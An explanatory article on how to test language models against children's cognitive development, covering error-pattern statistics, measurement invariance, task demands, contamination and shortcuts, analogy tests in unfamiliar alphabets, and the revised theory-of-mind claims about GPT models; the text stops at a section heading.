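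Within a task, the match was weaker. Correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. In mathematics, children had particular difficulty with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes, while models did better with three-dimensional ones. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation in mathematics for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because both models got every item right, which left no differences in difficulty to compare. Testing a claim that such a model uses the same process as children would require harder items.

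### Comparing the errors

A model and a group of children can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. For example, an item might have four options, A to D, where A is correct. If the children choose them with frequencies 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model with frequencies 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, both are right half the time, but the children's most common mistake is B and the model's is C.

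Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's frequencies are from the children's. For each option, it multiplies the children's frequency by the natural logarithm of that frequency divided by the model's, and then adds up the results:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.22

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the frequencies are identical, and there is no upper limit.

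Tan and colleagues grouped the children by estimated ability (θ) before making this comparison, because only the more able children saw the hardest items. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models answered most like high-ability children, and the smallest most like low-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, how closely the answers matched depended more on the model than on the children's ability. In mental rotation, the models hardly differed.

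A low divergence from young children's answers doesn't show that small models think like young children, because divergence also depends on accuracy. A model that guesses at random would show a similar pattern. It chooses each option with frequency 0.25, which puts it 0.22 nats from the children in the example, as close as the model that was right half the time. But it is 1.1 nats from abler children who choose the four options with frequencies 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The random guesser is closer to the weaker children only because they are often wrong too. An error comparison should therefore include a random guesser, and a model should be credited with childlike mistakes only if it comes closer to the children than the guesser does.

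At the other extreme, a model that is always right never chooses the wrong options that some children choose, so the formula would divide by zero for each of those options. Tan and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny number, 10⁻¹², to each frequency. The always-correct model is then 12.6 nats from the weaker children and again 1.1 nats from the abler ones, although it makes no mistakes to compare with theirs. Accuracy alone could therefore produce much of the link between large models and able children.

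Ten runs is also a small sample for this purpose. A model that picks an option 10% of the time will miss it in all ten runs about 35% of the time. If 10% of children pick that option, the miss adds roughly 2.5 nats, more than ten times the difference in the first example. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more precise comparisons would need many more runs. Their error results are useful for generating hypotheses about particular models and tasks, but they don't establish that any model reasons like a child.

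### Whether the test measures the same thing

Differences in item difficulty also affect what a total score means. Suppose counting problems have a difficulty of −1 and fractions a difficulty of 2 for children, and the reverse is true for a certain model. A child and the model both have an ability of 0.5. On a test with ten problems of each kind, the child gets about eight counting problems and two fractions right, while the model gets about two counting problems and eight fractions right. Both score 10, so a norm table gives them the same age. On a version for younger children, with twenty counting problems and no fractions, the child scores about 16 and the model about 4.

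This invented test lacks measurement invariance, which requires it to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score on an item, ξ the ability, y a particular level of that ability and g the group. F gives the probability of a given score or a lower one. Under this condition, if we already know a test-taker's ability, knowing whether it is a child or a model should not change our prediction of its answers. In the invented test, knowing this changes the prediction a lot.

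A norm table works for children because those with the same score have usually answered a similar mixture of easy and hard items correctly. Psychologists can't assume this even when they compare different groups of children. Xiao notes that a question may be harder in one country than in another because of the curriculum, the language or what children there know.

There is direct evidence that questions that are hard for people are often not hard for language models, although much of it comes from tests for older people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 language models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their answers to estimate each question's difficulty for them. The correlation between these difficulties and those for real test-takers was 0.13 for questions from the US medical licensing exam and 0.39 for mathematics questions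 from the SAT, an American college admission test. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for people, 70% were each answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

These low correlations partly reflect how well the models did. More than 90% of them could answer three-quarters of all the medical questions, so difficulty varied little across questions, which limits any correlation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found little or no correlation on most datasets, but some of its human measures are experts' ratings of difficulty, which are weaker evidence than test-takers' answers. The item correlations in LEVANTE-bench, which are the most relevant to claims about children, are also small.

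Personality tests fail more severely. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a battery of tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Favouring one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. This bias affects ability tests less because they have right answers and testers can shuffle the options.

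Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and design tests specifically for it. They compare a model's score on a human test to a reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. This argument is strong against using a norm table to assign a model a mental age, but weaker against a claim that a model and a child got the same score. If a model and a typical seven-year-old both get 36 of the same 40 problems right, their scores are equal however the answers were produced. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can give useful insights, and a test made only for AI couldn't settle a claim about children. But equal scores don't justify expecting the model to solve other problems that children with the same score can solve.

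A tester can check that expectation, but the standard methods need a sample from each group, and nobody has settled what counts as a representative sample of models. Sühr and colleagues point to a public leaderboard with about 4,500 entries, many of them based on a few original models. Twenty-one models may therefore be much less varied than 21 unrelated students.

A simpler check works for a single model. The tester takes item difficulties estimated from children's answers, finds the θ that best fits the model's total score, and uses both to predict how the model will do on each item. The tester then looks for items where the prediction fails. In the invented example, the model is predicted to solve 82% of the counting problems, but it solves 18%. With a gap that large, the tester should report the two kinds of problem separately and not give an age.

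### Norm tables and acting a given age

ChildAgentEval, the Wechsler-style benchmark that Shen and colleagues built, uses the usual steps for scoring a child, so a model's score depends partly on a norm table. The researchers count the points on each of the ten subtests and convert them into scaled scores with the table for the child's age. They combine the scaled scores into composites, on which the average child of that age gets 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A composite S can also be expressed as z = (S − 100)/15, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.

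GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when prompted to act as a seven-year-old and 52% when prompted to act as a sixteen-year-old. These nearly equal results correspond to overall composites of 131 and 103 in the norm tables. Most of the difference comes from the norms, since a sixteen-year-old needs far more points than a seven-year-old to get an average score.

GPT-5.4's overall score of 131 would put a seven-year-old at about the 98th percentile, but its composite scores are unlike those of an ordinary gifted child. By the seven-year-old norms, it scored 180 in both verbal ability and working memory, but only 70 in visual reasoning and 79 in processing speed. If children's scores follow a normal distribution, about one child in 20 million reaches 180. No realistic norm sample includes such children, so a score of 180 is extrapolated from the norm table rather than based on a comparison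 with real children.

Plain instructions produced weak or irregular trends across the four ages that Shen and colleagues requested. The table gives the percentage of available points that each of the three models from OpenAI and Google earned.

| Requested age | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53 | 37 | 46 |
| 10 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| 13 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| 16 | 52 | 39 | 44 |

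With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.4's scores became 41, 42, 49 and 50% for four age bands from 6–8 to 15–17. Four scores would fall in rising order by chance one time in 24, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all four commercial models' scores rose overall with age. GPT-5.4's rise was still small, at nine percentage points between age bands about nine years apart.

Li and colleagues found something similar with exam questions. When they told models to answer as a weak student, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. So the answers a model gives when told to act as a seven-year-old can't replace answers from real seven-year-olds. They are also a poor measure of the model's own ability, because the instruction may lower some scores but not others. Someone testing whether a model has reached a child's level should ask it to answer as well as it can, without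 telling it to act a certain age.

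## Checking what a pass or a failure shows

ChatGPT scored low on the shape puzzles when they were in a PDF file but solved them all from screenshots, so the low score was no evidence about its reasoning. A model may also answer an item correctly because the item was in its training data or some feature of it gives the answer away. Until a tester has looked for such explanations, neither a pass nor a failure shows whether a model has an ability that children have.

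### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in 1965 and applies it to language models. The distinction matters especially with young children, who often fail tests for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. A child may misunderstand the question, forget part of it or blurt out the first answer that comes to mind. These failures come from task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, but a researcher who required them to say the words would wrongly conclude that they understood none.

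In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) ask whether task demands also hide what language models can do, and whether the effect is greatest in weaker models. They distinguish reducing task demands from making a test easier. Using smaller numbers makes an arithmetic problem easier, while turning the same sum into a story changes the task demands but not the difficulty of the arithmetic.

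They tested 13 freely downloadable models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer users. One experiment compared production, in which the model had to write the answer, with forced choice, in which it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed wrong ones. Some problems were analogies between patterns of digits. Others were trick questions, such as one about a chair and a coat that together cost $13, where the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

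Another experiment compared asking a model about language with reading its probabilities directly. The researchers asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and separately checked which one it gave the higher probability. They also compared the two methods on predicting the last word of a passage.

Models generally did worse when the task demands were higher. For everything except word prediction, Hu and Frank measured this gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of right answers. For example, if a small model gets 20% right in production and 60% in forced choice, its gap is about 1.8. If a large model gets 80% and 90%, its gap is about 0.8. In the actual results, the gap also tended to be larger for smaller models. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and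 word prediction but not for the trick questions, and it was nearly absent in the Pythia family of models.

The researchers also tested ten saved versions of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training. The less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier in training. When a model seems to acquire an ability therefore depends partly on the test, just as children seem to learn the plural rule at two or at six depending on how a researcher checks.

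A possible reason weaker models lose more is that they can give the right answer a higher probability than the listed wrong answer, but not a higher probability than everything else they could write, which production usually requires. For example, a weak model might give the right answer a probability of 10%, a listed wrong answer 4% and some irrelevant phrase 15%. It would pass in forced choice and probably fail in production. Hu and Frank also suggest that larger models are better at interpreting a question and keeping track of intermediate results, though they didn't test that explanation directly.

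Guessing probably accounts for part of the gap between production and forced choice. A model with no relevant knowledge will write almost no right answers but will still pick some from a short list by chance. On the trick questions, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave quite different answers a much higher probability than either, so this is poor evidence that they could solve the problem. The grammar and word-prediction results are better evidence that task demands hide real knowledge, because guessing gives no advantage to either method.

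A model can also fail because it has misunderstood the instructions. In the n-back test of working memory, people see a series of letters and must remember the one that came n places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that the weakest models got 20% or less right when n was two or three, although they were nearly perfect when n was one. The researchers checked which version of the task best fitted each model's probabilities. They concluded that weak models scored poorly because they didn't understand the task, rather than because of a memory limit.

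Hu and Frank needed detailed probabilities, so they couldn't include closed commercial models. With those, a tester can still vary the settings and see whether a failure persists. A report of a pass or failure should state at least these:

- The prompt, including whether earlier questions and answers remain visible. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, tried five wordings on four models. The models' average accuracy ranged from 52% to 74%.
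- The answer format, including whether a right answer in the wrong layout counts.
- The reasoning budget, or how much working the model may produce before answering. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's o3 a set of 480 puzzles about the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved 68% at low effort and 77% at medium effort.
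- The tools, such as the ability to run code. Code hardly changed o3's scores on the number grids, though it helped considerably with pictures.
- The number of runs. When Beger and colleagues repeated 48 puzzles three times, overall accuracy was stable, but on nearly half of the puzzles the models' explanations changed in kind from one run to another.

The report should describe the children's conditions too. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the questions without preparation. Trying many prompts can instead favor the model. If a tester reports only the best result from five prompts, the model has had five chances where a child had one. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on practice items and then using it on the real ones.

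### Learned answers and shortcuts

A pass can mislead if the model's training data contained the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks. Outsiders usually can't check whether an item was in the data, because companies keep much of it secret. A pass can also mislead when the exact item wasn't in the data. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

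A shortcut is a feature of a test item that lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. In one test of common sense, a tree crashes through a roof, and the model must say what "it" refers to in "Now, I have to get it repaired." People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can choose "roof" from word statistics alone. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of such sentences, which nobody could answer by understanding them. Ananya reports that RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, where guessing gives 50%.

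Those nonsensical sentences are control items, which look like the test items but don't require the same reasoning. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst used similar controls in 1907 on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face, because he had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop. Other control items check for a skill that the test items require. If a test-taker can't name the next symbol in a list, failing a harder problem about that list is little evidence that it can't do the harder reasoning.

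An altered item changes a familiar one so that a memorised answer or a shortcut gives the wrong result. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the answer is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. GPT-4 did far better at ordinary addition than at addition in base 9. Researchers have altered stories about false beliefs in a similar way.

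Newly written items also help, since they can't be in a model's training data word for word, though similar ones may be. As with any changed test, researchers need to collect new answers from children.

A tester can also ask for the rule behind an answer. In one of the grid puzzles, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the numbers that appeared least often and took the second smallest, which happened to be right. With code available, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when the grids were given as numbers, and people solved 73% of the same puzzles. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, against about 7% of people's. This comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw colours and had no numbers to mislead them, and because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right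 answers. When o3 was given pictures, its accuracy understated how often it found the intended rule. It stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

### Analogies in three alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues used both altered items and control items, and they tested children. Their problems were letter-string analogies, such as "If `a b` changes to `a c`, what does `g h` change to?" Most people answer `g i`, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The researchers wrote five such problems, some involving doubling letters, skipping a letter or moving backwards. They also made versions in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet that began `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. In that alphabet, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` changes to `~ {`. Everyone received each alphabet as an ordered list, so nobody needed to know it beforehand.

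The human participants were 42 children aged 7 to 9 from one Dutch school and 62 adults. The researchers gave each of the four models about 55 versions of the test, made by shifting the letters or symbols along. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Group or model | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
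| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

With the ordinary alphabet, three of the four models scored higher than the children, although Claude's lead was small. With the symbol alphabet, all four scored well below the children. The University of Amsterdam announced that "children easily defeated AI", by 67% to 34%, but those figures are for the symbol alphabet. The scores for the ordinary alphabet, 73% for AI and 62% for the children, would have supported the opposite headline.

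An overall score would have hidden the difference. Averaged over the three alphabets, GPT-4o got 65% and the children 66%, and their scores on each of the five problems were within seven percentage points of each other. Someone who saw only those figures might have concluded that GPT-4o solved analogies much as eight-year-olds do.

The control items help explain why the models failed. In one set, the models only had to say which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble reading the symbol list can't easily explain the fall in its analogy score. Llama struggled with the symbols on this simpler task too, so its 27% is weaker evidence about analogies. Another set tested each rule separately. All four models could double a symbol, which doesn't depend on the order of the list, but had trouble moving backwards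 or two steps forwards.

Some details of the test probably made the models look worse. The researchers allowed each answer only ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out any reasoning. They also marked literal answers wrong, such as changing `g h` to `g c` because `a b` had become `a c`, although they accept that these answers are defensible. Counting them as right would have raised GPT-4o's overall score from 65% to 78%. The children never gave literal answers, so their errors differ from the models' however those answers are marked.

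The order of the symbols mattered as well. When Stevenson and colleagues put the symbols in the order of their standard computer codes, Claude's score in a smaller follow-up rose from 40% to 72%, as high as its Greek score. GPT-4o's score stayed at 60%. Claude's difficulty seems to have come more from the unfamiliar order than from the symbols themselves, which still fits the conclusion that its success depended on familiar material.

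Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attribute similar failures to a task demand. GPT-4 solved 22% of their letter-string problems in a shuffled alphabet. A version that could write and run code did about as well as adults, and it used code only to find each letter's position in the alphabet. When told not to use code, that version again scored about 22%. Without code, GPT-4 correctly gave the distance between two letters only 11% of the time, so Webb and colleagues conclude that its weakness was in counting and not in analogy.

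Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the right rule once it knew the positions, which simple copying from training data would not explain. Trouble with counting is a less convincing explanation for Claude's 22-point drop, because Claude could find neighbouring symbols. A claim about GPT-4 without tools should use the 22% result, since the children didn't have a computer to count for them.

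### Whether the altered items are harder for children too

A model's drop on altered items is hard to interpret if the change also makes them harder for people. Most eight-year-olds would fail base-9 addition, so failing it doesn't put a model below them. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which adapts experiments on children for small language models, describes problems that begin with false statements such as "All bears fly". Young children often answer these from what they know about the real world, but preschoolers follow the logic more often when an adult presents the problem as pretend.

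The tester therefore has to give the same alterations to children and compare the two drops:

extra drop = (model's original score − altered score) − (children's original score − altered score)

From the ordinary alphabet to symbols, GPT-4o's extra drop, meaning its drop minus the children's, is (85 − 48) − (62 − 67) = 42 percentage points. If the children had fallen from 62% to 25%, the extra drop would have been zero, and GPT-4o's result would not have suggested a special weakness. The children's score didn't fall, so the objection fails against this study. The researchers called the unfamiliar alphabets a "secret code", which may have helped the children a little. Practice may have helped too, because everyone met the same five rules in the same order in each alphabet, and this could have offset some extra difficulty.

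Altering a test doesn't always separate people from models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave altered analogies to adults and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple letter strings with shuffled letters or symbols, the adults' scores stayed high and the models' fell sharply. On harder letter strings, both groups did badly even before the change, so their scores had little room to fall. In puzzles with a grid of digits, moving the blank square lowered only the models' scores, while replacing the digits with symbols didn't lower either group's scores much. If Lewis and Mitchell had tried only replacing the digits, they would have seen no sign that the models were fragile.

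Findings about children need checking in the same way. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The first study's lead author disputed that reading, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Using the 2007 result to place a model below a six-month-old would have held the model to a standard that infants may not meet.

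### Results from newer models

Stevenson and colleagues published their study in April 2026, but the four models in the table date from 2024. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis and Mitchell left such models for later work. So the finding that children beat models on unfamiliar alphabets is well supported for those four models when they answer without writing out their steps. It can't support a claim about AI in general at the end of 2026.

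Similar tests of reasoning models give mixed results. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on 100 pattern puzzles with values in a range of 10 and on a version with a range of 1,000. The score of o1 fell slightly, from 88% to 86%, and that of o3-mini fell from 87% to 81%. On the parts that needed arithmetic, o1 fell from 80% to 68% and o3-mini from 81% to 61%. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for people too, so those falls are weak evidence that the models had memorised answers.

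Beger and colleagues ran a test closer to the symbol alphabet on a later reasoning model, GPT-5.2. They took the public ARC puzzles, the harder set of grid problems on which their own test was based, and replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols. The digits are arbitrary, so the change should make no difference to someone who has found the rule. In two runs, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they didn't give the symbol version to people. Still, the symbol scores are close to the 64% that people averaged on the same public set with colours. GPT-5.2's usual score seems to overstate its ability, but its symbol scores don't show that it is below an average person.

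In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models given two examples largely solved letter-string problems that move the last letter forwards, but still did worse on problems that move the first letter backwards. Moving backwards was also the hardest rule for Stevenson's children, who got 38% right on those problems, so this weakness alone wouldn't distinguish the models from eight-year-olds.

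A current reasoning model would probably do much better on the symbol alphabet than the models of 2024, because it could write out the list and number the symbols. Testing this would require new lists, since Stevenson and colleagues put their items online and later models may have trained on them. The tester should also give the new lists to children, and run the model with and without written working.

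### Reading the pattern of results

The table shows which conclusions common combinations of results support. The strength of that support also depends on the number of items and children.

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes original items and fails altered ones; children pass both | The original score overstates the model's ability, or the altered items contain a task demand that affects only the model | Control items for the prerequisites |
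| Model passes original items and fails altered ones; children do the same | The alteration is hard for both, so there is no sign that the model is weaker than the children | An alteration that children can handle |
| Model and children pass both original and altered items | The model's ability extends to this kind of change; it may still use a different process | Other alterations, and the errors |
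| Model fails open answers and passes multiple choice | It has some relevant knowledge but can't reliably produce the answer | Whether the score is well above guessing |
| Model fails when asked a question, but its probabilities favour the right answer | The wording or answer format may be hiding knowledge | Other wordings and formats |
| Model fails both the full problem and a control item for a prerequisite | It lacks the prerequisite; its reasoning on the full problem remains untested | A version that supplies the prerequisite |
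| Model does well on nonsensical control items | A shortcut produces at least part of its original score | New items without the shortcut |
| Model fails without tools and passes with them | The claim is true of the model with tools and false of the model alone | What the tool did |
| Model gives the right answer with a wrong or unintended rule | It may fail when the situation changes | New items where the two rules give different answers |
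| Model fails in every format and setting tried; children pass | That version of the model probably lacks the ability | The same items on newer versions |

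## Worked case: understanding other people's beliefs

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a language model was about as good as a nine-year-old at working out what other people believe. Unlike most developmental-level claims, this one included the names of the test and the model version and a source for the children's scores, so other researchers could check it. Kosinski revised the claim himself, and by August he put the same model level with three-year-olds.

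### The false-belief task

Psychologists often test theory of mind (working out what other people think) with a false-belief task, which asks someone to predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. Here is a short example:

> Nadia puts her scarf in a drawer and goes out to feed the rabbits. While she is outside, her father moves the scarf to a hook behind the door. Nadia comes back for her scarf. Where will she look first?

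The right answer is the drawer, where Nadia thinks the scarf is. A child who says "on the hook" has given its real location instead. This is an unexpected-transfer task. In an unexpected-contents task, a container holds something other than what its label shows, and the child has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. In second-order tasks, which are harder, the child has to say what one character thinks another believes.

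Children usually pass the standard false-belief tests from about age four, and three-year-olds usually fail. Psychologists later suspected that the tests also required language skills and self-control, so they designed simpler ones that record where a child looks (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*). Infants of 15 months seemed to pass those, though other researchers dispute what their looking shows. The age at which children understand false beliefs therefore depends on the test, as it does for the plural rule.

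### Forty stories and a nine-year-old

Kosinski's research assistants, who didn't know his hypothesis, wrote 20 new tasks of each type so that the models could not have seen the exact stories in training. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model had to continue three separate sentences. One was about what the bag really contained, and another began "She believes that the bag is full of". The third tested the same belief indirectly, with "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". Each task also had a reversed version, in this case with the popcorn and chocolate swapped, and a model solved the task only if it got all six answers right.

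The best model was davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022. For Sam's story, it gave a 100% probability to "popcorn" as the real contents and 99% to "chocolate" as what Sam believed they were. It solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 93% overall. No children took Kosinski's tasks. He compared the models with children in a 2012 study, where five-year-olds had scored 43%, and concluded that davinci-003 performed like a nine-year-old. By the same comparison, a version from January 2022 that solved 70% performed like a seven-year-old.

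Kosinski did check whether the model was choosing a word because the story mentions it often. The popcorn story used both possible answers equally often. He also shuffled the words of one story of each type into 10,000 random orders. The model then got all three answers right 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for a story about a cat. Both rates are below the 12.5% expected from picking between the two words at random, so word counts alone don't explain its success on the original stories.

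But the character's belief was false in all 40 tasks, so a model that had merely learned to say that the character gets it wrong would have passed them all. Kosinski had some evidence that the model wasn't doing this. When he added sentences to the cat story in which John watches the cat being moved, the model's probability that John would look in the old place fell from 80% to 10%. This was a good check, but he did it on only one story.

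### The transparent bag

The same month, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman altered Kosinski's two example stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one version, Sam's bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. The model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag.

The model did better on the indirect sentence about what Sam loves eating, where it rated "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a mistake there too, but then found that he had typed two spaces before one of the sentences. With the extra space, the model rated "chocolate" more likely. A typing error that no child listening to the story would notice could therefore change the model's answer about Sam. The model also went wrong on seven other alterations. In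 one, it predicted that the man who had moved the cat would think the cat was still in the old place.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorised answers rather than credit it with 99% success. This is a good argument against claiming that the machine has learned the general method, but a weaker one against claiming that it has reached a child's level, since many eight-year-olds also know 3 × 7 and can't do 213 × 261.

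Ullman assumed that his alterations wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested 757 people on alterations of this kind. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues point out that these stories also require physical reasoning, such as knowing what someone can see through a transparent box. Since adults do understand false beliefs, failing one of these stories isn't enough to show that a model doesn't.

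### How nine became three

Kosinski kept revising the study. A March 2023 version took its figures for children from a different source, a 2001 analysis of many earlier studies, and put davinci-003 at the level of seven-year-olds. The August version, more cautiously titled *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, made the tasks much stricter by adding true-belief controls, in which the character knows the truth. In Nadia's story, for example, she might watch through the window as her father moves the scarf. A model that always predicts that the character is mistaken will fail this control. Each task now had one false-belief story, three controls and reversed versions of all four.

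The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, in November 2024.

| Version | Stories in each task | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2, all with false beliefs | 93%, "nine-year-old" | Not tested |
| August 2023 | 8, including true-belief controls | 35%, "three-year-old" | 90%, "seven-year-old" |
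| November 2024 | 8, including true-belief controls | 20% | 75%, "six-year-old" |

These revisions undermine the original claim more than Ullman's examples do, because they cover all 40 tasks. They also show how much the age assigned to a model can depend on scoring. Kosinski explains that in the final version, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. If it answers each prompt correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it solves p¹⁶ of the tasks. A model that answers 90% of prompts correctly would then solve only about 19% of the tasks, and one that answers 98% correctly would solve about 72%. These figures are rough because mistakes probably cluster in the harder tasks, but davinci-003 could have answered most prompts correctly and still solved only 20% of the tasks.

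The children in the earlier studies had easier conditions than the models. Kosinski notes that they had toys, drawings or puppets to help them, often answered yes-or-no questions, and didn't have to solve several versions of each task. Under the rule for models, a six-year-old who is right 90% of the time would solve only about a fifth of Kosinski's tasks. Children may find the controls hard too, since he cites research on a "true belief" error among children aged four to six. The ages he gives the models are therefore probably lower than they would be if children had been tested under the same rules. Measuring the difference would require giving the 16 prompts to children.

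### Children and adults on the same tests

Van Duijn and colleagues tested 11 models and 73 children from two schools in the Netherlands. The 37 younger children, aged seven and eight, took first-order and second-order false-belief tests and the Strange Stories test, which covers lies, jokes and sarcasm. The 36 older children, aged nine and ten, answered questions about beliefs nested up to five levels deep.

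Four of the models, including GPT-4, scored well above the younger children on first-order false beliefs. But the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on a test that most children are supposed to pass by age five. They had to read the story on a screen and type their answers. One of the three points was for saying where the character would look, and the other two were for explaining why. With an average of 1.35 points, every child could have given the right place and then lost most of the marks for the explanation. So the models' lead may owe a lot to their skill at writing explanations. On the second-order story the children averaged 0.225, or about 0.7 points, which means at least about a third of them must have got the place wrong.

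Van Duijn and colleagues also tested davinci-003, the model that Kosinski had compared to a nine-year-old, and it did poorly on the false-belief stories. They think it did poorly because they asked it open questions, while Kosinski had let it complete sentences. The format also affected ChatGPT's results on the shape puzzles.

The other results were mixed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the children overall on second-order false beliefs but scored well below them when the story was entirely new. On Strange Stories, new plots made almost no difference to the larger models' scores, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models can learn from plenty of irony and white lies in books and online forums, but from less material about how people behave in physical situations. That would explain why the false-belief stories were harder, though the study didn't test this explanation.

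Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with adults on five tests, running each model in 15 separate chats. On the false-belief test, all three models and the adults had nearly perfect scores, even on new stories. This supports a claim that the models could solve standard false-belief tasks, but it can't show what age group the models match, because six-year-olds and adults can both pass.

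GPT-4 beat the adults on irony, hints and Strange Stories, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, or tactless remark. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story, rather than give the expected answer, no. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead which was more likely, that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every item right. It had scored low because it avoided committing to an answer, not because it couldn't infer what Lisa knew.

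Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It beat the adults on the original faux pas test, but follow-up stories suggested that it tended to say the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied. The original scores alone would have ranked Llama 2 above people and people above GPT-4 in social understanding, but neither ranking held when the questions changed.

### Newer models and a reversed order

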